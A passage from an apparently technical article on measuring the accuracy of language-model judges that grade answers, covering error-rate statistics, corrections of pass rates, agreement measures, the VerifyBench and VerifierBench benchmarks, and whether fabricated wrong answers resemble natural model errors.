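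### Getting both answers to a question right

Suppose the 500 true answers and the 500 fabricated ones belong to the same 500 questions, one of each per question. If the judge's 40 errors fall on 40 different questions, it gets both answers right on 460 questions, or 92%. If they fall on 20 questions, two on each, it gets both right on 480, or 96%. J is 0.92 in either case, because it equals the share of questions with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong.

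A judge that always gives the same verdict scores lower by question than by answer. Accepting everything scores 50% when each answer counts separately and 0% when both answers to a question must be judged correctly. A judge that flips a coin for each answer gets 50% and 25%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports an example from software security, where models classify pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one not. A modified version of gpt-oss-20b labelled both functions "vulnerable" in 99% of pairs. It classified both correctly in 0.6% of pairs, but would have been right about half the time if each function had been scored separately.

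Pairwise grading is easier than grading single answers. A judge that scores the true answer 0.9 and the fabricated one 0.8 chooses correctly between them, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept both. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge can reliably accept or reject single answers.

### Verdicts that nobody can read

Suppose a judge writes 465 YES, 10 NO and 25 unreadable verdicts for the 500 correct answers. Dropping the unreadable ones gives a true positive rate of 465/475, or 97.9%. Counting them as rejections gives 465/500, or 93.0%. For wrong answers, counting unreadable verdicts as rejections favours the judge, because rejection is the correct verdict.

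Dropping them also changes which answers the judge is scored on. If the judge tends to fail on long or difficult answers, the remaining answers are easier, and two judges that fail on different answers are scored on different sets. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this problem for refusals, which it counts separately from malformed verdicts, and reports how many verdicts each score is based on.

It makes sense to count an unreadable verdict the way the finished system will treat it. For example, if the training code gives a reward only for YES, an unreadable verdict on a correct answer is a false negative. Evaluators should also report the share of unreadable verdicts separately for correct and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi include the invalid-response rate in their recommended reporting protocol.

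How unreadable verdicts are counted often matters little, but it can matter a lot for a single judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*, seven models gave 52,500 verdicts on answers from the two VerifyBench sets, and 94.2% were readable. The smallest model produced unreadable output 23% of the time. The choice between counting unreadable verdicts as YES, counting them as NO and dropping them changed the total error rate by less than 2 percentage points for five models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

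The cause may be the software rather than the judge's ability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a generation bug made about 24% of one judge's verdicts unreadable. When the researchers required a fixed format, at least 99.8% of every judge's verdicts were valid. A fixed format doesn't help if the verdict contradicts the reasoning. In the software security study, three other models read the full analyses by the model that kept writing "vulnerable", and agreed with its stated verdict in only 63% to 66% of cases. When the researchers used these readings in place of the stated verdicts, the model's score for getting both functions right rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%.

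### Correcting a measured pass rate

If you know a judge's error rates, you can work back from the measured pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. Then

p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + J × θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / J

For the 1,000 answers above, this gives (0.132 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.10, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

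The correction assumes that both error rates are the same in use as they were in the test. The share of correct answers can differ, so error rates measured on a balanced set can be used to correct the pass rate when only 10% of answers are correct. But if this judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers that a model really gives, instead of the 4% measured on fabricated ones, it accepts 96 + 90 = 186 of the 1,000 answers. The corrected pass rate is then (0.186 − 0.04) / 0.92, or 15.9%, while the true rate is 10%.

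An alternative called prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating the two error rates. People grade a random sample of the answers the judge grades, and you subtract the difference between the judge's pass rate and theirs on that sample from the judge's pass rate on all the answers. If the judge accepts 26 of 200 sampled answers and people accept 20, the difference is 3 percentage points, and a measured pass rate of 13.2% becomes 10.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and they found the same in simulations.

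This correction needs a sample with the same share of correct answers as the set being scored, as Lee and colleagues point out. A balanced verification set won't work. In the test with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, the judge accepted 500 answers in total, so its excess was zero and subtracting it would leave the pass rate at 13.2%.

Error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with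 a confidence interval that excluded zero.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model compared and the difference in J between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

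A low J makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by it. An error of one point in the measured pass rate becomes an error of 1.1 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.92, and 11 points when J is 0.09. A measured failure rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge reports no failures, its verdicts put no upper limit on the true failure rate.

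### How precise the figures are

The judge accepted 20 of 500 fabricated answers, but another 500 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The textbook 95% confidence interval is 4% ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 2.3% to 5.7%. This formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. A common adjustment adds two errors and two correct verdicts before calculating, which gives 22 errors in 504 and an interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. If one answer in ten is correct and the true positive rate is 96%, the judge's precision in use could be from 64% to 80% across that interval.

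A judge that rejected all 500 fabricated answers in a test could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for this by treating a measured error rate of zero as an uncertain estimate.

Uncertainty in either of the judge's error rates makes the corrected pass rate uncertain too. In the example, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 7.1% to 12.8%. Grading a million answers instead of 1,000 would still leave a margin of about 1.7 points either way, because it wouldn't improve the estimates of the error rates. More test answers would improve them, and wrong ones would help most because most of the answers being graded are wrong. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the most efficient way to divide a fixed number of test answers here is to use roughly seven wrong answers for every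 correct one, rather than an equal number of each.

Lee and colleagues compared using the correction with spending the same human effort on grading the model's answers directly. For a judge with equal error rates and very large samples, the correction can be more precise than direct grading only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Fabricated answers change this calculation because their labels need little human effort, but they may give the wrong error rates.

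All these intervals assume that each answer is an independent trial. Five fabricated answers to one question aren't, since a judge that misreads the question may accept them all. If each question has n answers and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites as the design effect. With 100 questions, five answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 500 answers are then worth about 167 independent ones, and the interval around 4% widens to about 1.8% to 8.4%. A correlation this high is plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite one of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although some of it may come from the difficulty of the prompts.

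*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of related questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) can instead resample whole questions, with all their answers, and recalculate the score each time. Neither method solves the problem of a very small dataset. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard intervals fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, and proposes a Bayesian model for clustered questions.

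*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines these steps. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The researchers used these results to correct the share of similar pairs, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers and varying the two error rates. They state that they assume the error rates are constant across all the pairs.

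### Agreement with another judge

Human labels take time to collect, so researchers often measure a judge's agreement with a stronger model instead. Zhao and colleagues did this in the first version of their paper. They collected 2,500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to questions in five datasets, and compared each judge's verdicts with GPT-4o's. Five judges agreed with GPT-4o on 95% or 96% of the answers. But GPT-4o makes mistakes too, and in another test it accepted some responses that contained no answer.

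A judge that repeated all of GPT-4o's mistakes would agree with it 100% of the time. If a judge agrees with GPT-4o on 96% of answers, its accuracy can be up to 4 points above or below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 94% on VerifyBench and 84% on VerifyBench-Hard. On sets like these, a judge with 96% agreement could score from 90% to 98% on the first and from 80% to 88% on the second.

Two judges also agree some of the time by chance, especially if both usually give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

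κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge says YES. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the revised version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report kappa instead of raw agreement. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of the answers, has a kappa of 0.89. The smallest Qwen judge agreed on 56% and has a kappa of only 0.10. Zhao and colleagues also graded 500 of the answers themselves, and GPT-4o's kappa with these human labels was 0.90. Its agreement with the human labels is much better evidence that GPT-4o is accurate on ordinary answers than its agreement with other models.

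Kappa, like accuracy, depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. In the 500-and-500 test, chance agreement between the judge and the true labels is 0.5 and kappa is 0.92, the same as J. When only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct, chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa falls to 0.81, although the judge's error rates haven't changed. Collot and colleagues therefore prefer J when the truth is known, and see kappa as a measure of consistency between raters.

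Several judges can share the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that counted errors as hallucinations by AI agents that had only reported them. Three new judges largely reproduced its verdicts when the researchers scored them by the same rule. When the researchers counted only errors that an agent had itself asserted, the new judges agreed with one another on about 95% to 96% of items (kappa 0.75 to 0.79), but much less with the original judge. The researchers had not yet finished the human labels needed to show which verdicts were correct.

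A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on choosing between two responses. Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdicts when asked again, but was the judge most biased by the order of the responses. Agreement with people's preferences doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, where human experts chose the response they preferred, but only about twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct response.

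When a judge and a reference grader disagree, the error is sometimes the grader's. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's verdicts matched those of a strict string-matching program on 96.6% of 1,770 outcomes. Most of the disagreements were on responses that the program couldn't parse, for example because the answer was in bold type. On the outcomes it could parse, agreement was 98.2%.

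## How judges do on answers that models really gave

A natural error is a wrong answer that a model gives while trying to answer a question. People have to label such answers, which is slow, so benchmark builders usually let language models choose which answers people will label, and that choice affects the scores.

JudgeBench (2024), an early test set, paired a right and a wrong response from the same model to the same question, so the judge had little chance to decide by writing style. In the sets below, the judge instead sees one answer at a time, along with a reference answer.

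### Two benchmarks named VerifyBench

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning problems from 41 sources and sorted them by whether the answer was a number, an expression, a multiple-choice option or text. They took 2,000 of each type, and 22 models answered all 8,000 questions. Llama-3.3-70B graded the 176,000 answers, and the team kept four per question, two that Llama had accepted and two it had rejected. At least two people labelled each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The finished set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

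The best judge scores about 96% on this set, where guessing would give 50%. Small models can also do well. Qwen3-4B scores 92.0%, ahead of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B at 83.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B scores only 81.1% and Llama-3.2-3B only 61.0%. Most judges depend heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9% and Qwen3-8B from 94.0% to 75.8%.

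For VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open-weight models wrote about 1.45 million answers, and five strong judges graded them. The team kept only answers on which the judges split three to two, and people labelled 2,000 of these. Removing unsuitable items left 1,000 answers, 291 of them correct. The highest score Yan and colleagues report for this set is GPT-4o's 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% a judge would get by rejecting every answer. The 84% given earlier for GPT-4o comes from a different set of results.

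GPT-4o's score of 72.6% is its accuracy on answers that split five judges three to two, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o is wrong about the answers that models give in general. The selection left out every answer on which at least four of the judges agreed, probably the great majority. In a three-to-two split, either two or three judges are right, so the five judges' average accuracy on these answers had to be between 40% and 60% when the team selected them. A judge with different weaknesses can score much higher. VerifyBench-Hard also leaves out any wrong answer that all five judges accepted, so it can't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

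Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the name *VerifyBench* for a different benchmark, which has 3,989 university-level or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote all the answers, which average 4,553 tokens and often include expressions of doubt and corrections. Two annotators labelled each answer, a third person reviewed the labels, and 45% of the answers were correct. A score on this benchmark therefore measures how a judge handles long answers from one model, while Yan and colleagues' set covers shorter and longer answers from 22 models.

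Several of the judges in the science test belong to the xVerify family, small models trained on GPT-4o's verdicts to check answers. When the judges saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens, the largest of these, xVerify-9B, scored 90.9%. Qwen3-14B, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 91.1%, but the larger Qwen3-32B scored only 84.7%. xVerify-9B did better in chemistry (96.2%) than in mathematics (82.8%).

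### Sets made from disputed answers

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the idea behind VerifyBench-Hard further. They gathered more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models to questions from 15 datasets, then filtered them in stages. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes first gave verdicts without reasoning, and the team discarded every response on which they agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a pool of training data. People labelled the others, and most of the valuable cases went into the test set, VerifierBench.

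VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. About 7% of the set has this label. Of the rest, roughly 40% of the answers are correct and 60% are wrong. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear margin of error. They also asked annotators to explain each label, and sorted the explanations into more than 30 recurring patterns of error. They used these patterns to write extra training examples for their judge, CompassVerifier.

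For *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test, SCI-VerifyBench, from models' responses to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. They then rewrote answers into equivalent forms specific to each field, and models and experts labelled the results. The rewriting makes unusual notation more common than in the models' own answers, so a judge's score depends partly on how many rewrites the set contains.

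### What rule-based checkers get wrong

Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on real model answers, rather than constructed ones like Xin's rewrites, described earlier. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used in reinforcement learning and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing it with the reference answer. On 1,000 responses that people also labelled, GPT-4o agreed closely with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

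On answers from the strongest of the four models, all three rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, so almost everything they accepted was correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. On general science questions, Hugging Face's checker, Math-Verify, accepted just 47% of the correct answers.

These false negatives become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be longer expressions that can be written in more ways. A rule that works on the current model's answers can therefore miss more correct answers from a stronger one.

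Huang and colleagues then had language models judge only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, which is a harder test than judging a random sample. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Judge | Trained to check answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 0.79 | 0.59 |
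| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The precision of random guessing is the share of correct answers in the sample, so about 17% of the rejected answers were correct, or 170 out of 1,000. Qwen2.5-7B would accept about 87 of those 170 and about 17 of the 830 wrong answers. That means it rejects about half of the correct answers and accepts about 2% of the wrong ones. The general-verifier would accept about as many wrong answers (16) but more of the correct ones (146).

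The trained judges' lead may not come entirely from training, because they also had a better prompt, which included the original question. The labels came from GPT-4o, whose high agreement with people was measured on the whole set, including many easy answers. It may be less reliable on answers that a program couldn't match, so some of the "wrong" answers that the judges accepted may have been correct.

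Smaller judges sometimes make reasoning errors that lead them to reject simple answers a rule would have accepted. Running the rule-based checker Math-Verify first prevents this. The combination raised recall by about 3 percentage points over the rules alone and kept precision above 98%.

### Equivalent answers and units

Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench results show that judges' accuracy on real attempts varies with the form of the answer. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numeric answers overall but 78.1% on equations. Llama-3.3-70B scored 70.3% on equations, and even Qwen3-32B fell to 87.5%.

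Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected an unsimplified answer because it looked different from the reference, without working out whether the two were equal. If the reference is y = 2x + 1 and the candidate is 2x − y + 1 = 0, for example, the judge has to rearrange terms before it can compare them. In a milder case from their set, the reference gives a point as a column of two numbers, −11 above 20, and the response ends with (−11, 20). The annotators marked the response correct.

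In other subjects, too, the same answer can be written in different ways. Chemists can write the same ion as HOOC–COO⁻, which shows its structure, or as HC₂O₄⁻, which gives only the number of each atom. Li and colleagues told their annotators to accept both common and systematic names, so "sodium chloride" matches "NaCl". In biology, annotators accepted Latin, technical and everyday names if they referred to the same thing.

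The algebra that helps a judge with the equation above can also lead it to accept answers it should reject. One error pattern in VerifierBench involves questions that ask for an expression in its simplest form. When a response gives an equal expression that still needs simplifying, judges tend to accept it because the values match, even though it doesn't meet the question's requirement.

Units require a similar decision. If the reference is 5 m/s, then 18 km/h is correct and 5 km/h is wrong, even though only the second has the same number as the reference. The annotators of the science set had to check both the conversion and the physical dimension. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) graded most of their experiments with Gemma-2-27b because it was cheaper, but switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro for grade-school mathematics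 because they found it noticeably better at evaluating numbers.

Judges and annotators can also disagree over a minus sign. One question in Yan and colleagues' set says that Zoe picked five apples and six are still on the tree, and asks for the difference. The reference answer is 1, and the response calculates 5 − 6 = −1. The annotators marked the response correct, presumably because a difference between two amounts can be taken in either order. A judge from OpenAI's gpt-oss family rejected it because 1 and −1 are not equal, and another annotator could reasonably have done the same.

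### Several answers and missing parts

When a question's answer consists of several values, their order usually doesn't matter, but judges often reject a response that lists them in a different order from the reference. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on these answers and Llama-3.3-70B scored 79.0%, each more than 7 points below its average for numbers.

The reference answer can be ambiguous. If it lists three values, the question may require all three or any one of them. VerifierBench includes cases where any one value is enough, but judges reject a response for giving only one. The judge needs the question to tell which rule applies, so a judge that sees only the response and the reference would have to guess.

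A response can also contain more than one possible answer. A question in Yan and colleagues' set asks how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The correct answer is 12. The response finds six positive and six negative integers but gives 6 as its final answer, so the annotators marked it wrong. Li and colleagues used the same rule for their science set, where a response is wrong if it derives the right result but states a different one at the end. A lenient judge might add the two sixes itself and mark the integer response correct.

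Multiple-choice answers can contradict themselves in a similar way, when a response gives the letter of the right option but the text of another. Liu and colleagues count it as a mistake to accept such a response, and report that judges tend to do so.

Missing items are hard to notice in a long list. One question in VerifyBench-Hard asks for 19 words in alphabetical order. The response gives a numbered list in the right order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot", so the annotators marked it wrong. Since the answer is in the hard set, two or three of the five judges used to select it must have accepted it. Checking the response for each of the 19 words would have revealed the mistake, and a short program could have done this.

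In another item from the hard set, the question is whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, "yes or no", and the reference answer is "no". The response ends, "No, the context does not provide enough information to determine" whether it did. The annotators marked this correct because it contains the word "no", but the full sentence means that the question can't be answered. Some of the disagreement among judges on this set comes from cases like this one, where the label depends on a convention.

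### Long responses and the judge's instructions

A judge can read a long response in full, or a program can first extract the final answer, typically from the box that mathematics models put around it. Extraction takes less compute, but the answer may make no sense without the text before it, and the program may pick out the wrong part. When Li and colleagues tried both, xVerify-9B scored 89.1% with the extracted answer and 91.0% with the full response. The thousands of extra tokens did not lower this judge's score, and the context may have raised it slightly.

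The limit on the length of the judge's own output made a bigger difference. When Li and colleagues set it to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gave no valid verdicts on full responses, because they write out their reasoning first. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, one of them became the most accurate judge in the test, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, which usually answers directly, fell from 85.3% to 81.2%.

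All the judges in that test used the prompt xVerify's developers had written for it. This kept the instructions constant but gave xVerify an advantage, since the general models might have done better with a prompt written for them. Liu and colleagues found that no single prompt worked well for all their datasets. DeepSeek-V3's verdict on the same response often changed when they reworded the prompt, and they had to write a Chinese prompt to get reliable verdicts on a set of factual questions in Chinese. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model with the prompt, output limit and form of answer used in the test.

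### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers, and others by rejecting correct ones. Yan and colleagues say that VerifyBench-Hard contains a large share of wrong answers because larger models tend to accept them. Li and colleagues found that general models were more lenient than models trained to check answers.

xVerify-8B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on the science set, 90.1% and 91.1%, but xVerify-8B accepted 85.5% of the correct answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 93.7%. Since their accuracy was so close, Qwen3-14B must also have accepted more of the wrong answers. xVerify-8B was strict almost entirely in mathematics, where it accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers, compared with 96.5% in chemistry. How strict or lenient a judge is can therefore depend on the kind of answer.

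Huang and colleagues tested judges on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted and found the opposite of the pattern on the science set. The trained judges accepted more of the correct answers than general models such as Qwen2.5-7B did. The general models rejected half of the correct answers and accepted very few wrong ones. Those correct answers were unusual, since the rules had already accepted the ordinary ones, and a judge will often reject an answer when it can't determine whether two complicated expressions are equal.

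Developers can check whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones by having people grade a small sample of the same answers. Singh, Su and Howard (2026) did this in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they used to filter training data. The model compared generated answers to questions about database tables with the reference answers. People disagreed with nine of 57 verdicts. The paper reports eight false negatives and one false positive, and concludes that the judge is conservative.

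The paper's percentages complicate this. It gives a precision of 70.37% for answers the judge accepted and 96.67% for those it rejected. These correspond to 19 out of 27 and 29 out of 30. If the figures are precision, as labeled, 8 of the 27 accepted answers were wrong, which would make the judge lenient. If they are actually recall, the judge rejected 8 of 27 correct answers and accepted 1 of 30 wrong ones.

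Another check in the same paper supports the second reading. People graded 30 of the solutions that had passed the filter and gave all of them full marks for correctness. If three in ten accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 30 with no wrong answers would be extremely unlikely. So the judge was probably strict, with a false negative rate of about 30%. That estimate is based on only 27 correct answers, so the true rate could be from about 16% to 49%.

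This was the safer kind of error for the training set that Singh and colleagues were building. However, they used the same judge to score their finished models, so they say their reported results are probably a lower bound.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

A reference-based judge should ignore its own opinion. On ordinary questions you can't tell whether it does, because the reference and the judge's knowledge usually agree. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made them disagree by replacing the reference with a false one.

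Lee and colleagues took questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure entities), SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). For each question, they made a false reference in one of two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as another person's name. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. In one example about a goalkeeper, the random swap replaced the original reference, Gianluigi Buffon, with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap replaced it with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Lee and colleagues kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own answers.

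A model then wrote two candidate answers in full sentences, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. These answers are constructed, and a model trying to answer the question would hardly ever name Joyce John II. Each judge graded both candidates twice, once with each reference. The correct verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference in the prompt, so with Lehmann as the reference, the judge should accept the Lehmann answer and reject the Buffon answer. People checked the swaps, the candidates and the labels.

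Most judges scored above 90% when given the true reference. The table shows the results on SciQ, where false references lowered scores the most.

| Judge | Random swap: true reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: true reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
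| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% here, because half of the candidates don't match the false reference. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by its own knowledge would score close to 0%, since it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored below 50%, so they must have accepted some true answers that contradicted the reference. The largest losses came from judges rejecting candidates that matched the false reference.

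The drop occurred mainly because the new reference conflicted with the judge's own answer, rather than because the reference had been changed. To test this, Lee and colleagues found questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the new reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answer.

Two further results fit this explanation. Judges followed the reference less often when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. On FreshQA, they followed it more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. A model has less reason to be confident about facts that change quickly.

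Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models, and within the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families some larger judges had bigger drops than smaller ones. But their results also show large differences between models. GPT-5, the newest judge in the comparison, had nearly overcome the problem, losing at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the eight tests. Qwen3-30B did far better when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

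Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason was less successful. On SciQ with random swaps, its accuracy with the true reference and with the false one differed by 48.7 points. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning widened this gap to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave the model more opportunity to retrieve stored knowledge. With plausible swaps, the same prompt narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points. More direct instructions reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1 points, but GPT-4o still got a large share of very simple comparisons wrong.

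These failures matter whenever an answer key contains mistakes or goes out of date. If the key has the wrong date for a historical event and the policy gives the right one, a judge that follows the key rejects the answer, while a judge that relies on its own knowledge may accept it and reward the policy for being correct. But if the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, the second judge may reject a correct answer about last month's election. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether the key or the judge was wrong.

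## Whether fabricated mistakes can stand in for real ones

The judge in the 500-and-500 test accepted 4% of the fabricated answers. Anyone who then trusts it to grade a model's answers assumes that it will also accept about 4% of the model's natural errors. That step relies on four premises:

1. The fabricated answers resemble the wrong answers that the judge will meet in use.
2. The judge rejects them because they are wrong, and not because of a surface mark such as length or style.
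3. The labels don't share the judge's own mistakes.
4. The judge's error rates stay the same when a different model writes the answers.

Suppose the judge actually accepts 20% of natural errors and grades 1,000 answers, 100 of them correct. The table compares the result with what users would expect from the test.

| | Expected from the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 36 of 900 (4%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
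| Correct answers accepted | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Measured pass rate | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| Precision | 72.7% | 34.8% |
| Pass rate after the standard correction | 10.0% | 25.7% |

The correction barely helps because it uses the 4% false positive rate from the test. It gives (0.276 − 0.04) / 0.92, or 25.7%, when the true accuracy is 10%. With the real false positive rate of 20%, it would give (0.276 − 0.20) / 0.76, or 10%. This error can't be detected from the verdicts alone, because a model that got 25.7% of its answers right would have the same 27.6% pass rate if the judge really did accept only 4% of wrong answers. Grading more answers would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

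### How far fabricated answers resemble natural errors

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort tests of error detection by where the errors come from. Some tests use errors that models make on their own, some use errors that models make under conditions arranged to cause them, and some use constructed errors. They treat a score as depending on both the detector and the test, so a score on constructed errors doesn't automatically apply to natural ones.

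How well a model rejects wrong answers can depend heavily on which ones it is shown. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London". They also created wrong answers that were unusually hard to reject, by teaching models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and later retraining them on a changed answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the new and the old answer when asked to check them. A test built from randomly chosen wrong answers would have missed this problem, though these models were judging from memory, without a reference.

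Few studies directly compare how one judge handles fabricated and real mistakes. *SynClaimEval* (2025) comes close, reporting F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for models that check claims. GPT-4o scored 0.97 on the paper's own synthetic set, 0.71 on the UniSummEval benchmark and 0.81 on the FinDver benchmark. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.93, 0.71 and 0.74 on the same sets. The three sets contain different tasks, so the drop may have little to do with fabrication.

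*RealMath-Eval* (2026) represents mistakes in mathematical reasoning as points in a semantic space and finds that language models' errors cluster more tightly than people's. The ten main directions of variation account for 62.46% of the variance in the models' errors and 56.15% in the human ones. This difference matters most when the judge will grade students. A judge that grades a language model will be grading model errors anyway, although a mistake written on request may still differ from one made while trying to answer.

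Fabricated errors can also match natural ones closely and still be a poor substitute. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication attempts in which a fine-tuned model had made a calculation error. The researchers cut each attempt off just before the first wrong step and had their error generator propose 10,000 wrong steps in its place. The proposals included nearly all of the model's actual errors, often with high probability. Yet training on the injected errors did not teach models to correct themselves. This result is about training, and testing a judge makes different demands, but it shows that fabricated errors can cover the right types without having the same effect as real ones.

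### Synthetic reasoning that a model would not have written

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, directly measured one kind of resemblance between fabricated and real mistakes. They needed examples of wrong reasoning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about sound recordings. They sampled some from the model itself, keeping the responses that ended in a wrong answer. For others, they asked a larger language model to write a plausible but incorrect version of correct reasoning.

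They then calculated how likely the Qwen model was to write each text, measured by the negative log-likelihood per token. A value of x corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻ˣ for each token. The table gives the values, with the probabilities in brackets.

| Text | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own wrong reasoning | 0.767 (46%) | 1.615 (20%) |
| Synthetic wrong reasoning | 2.510 (8%) | 1.948 (14%) |
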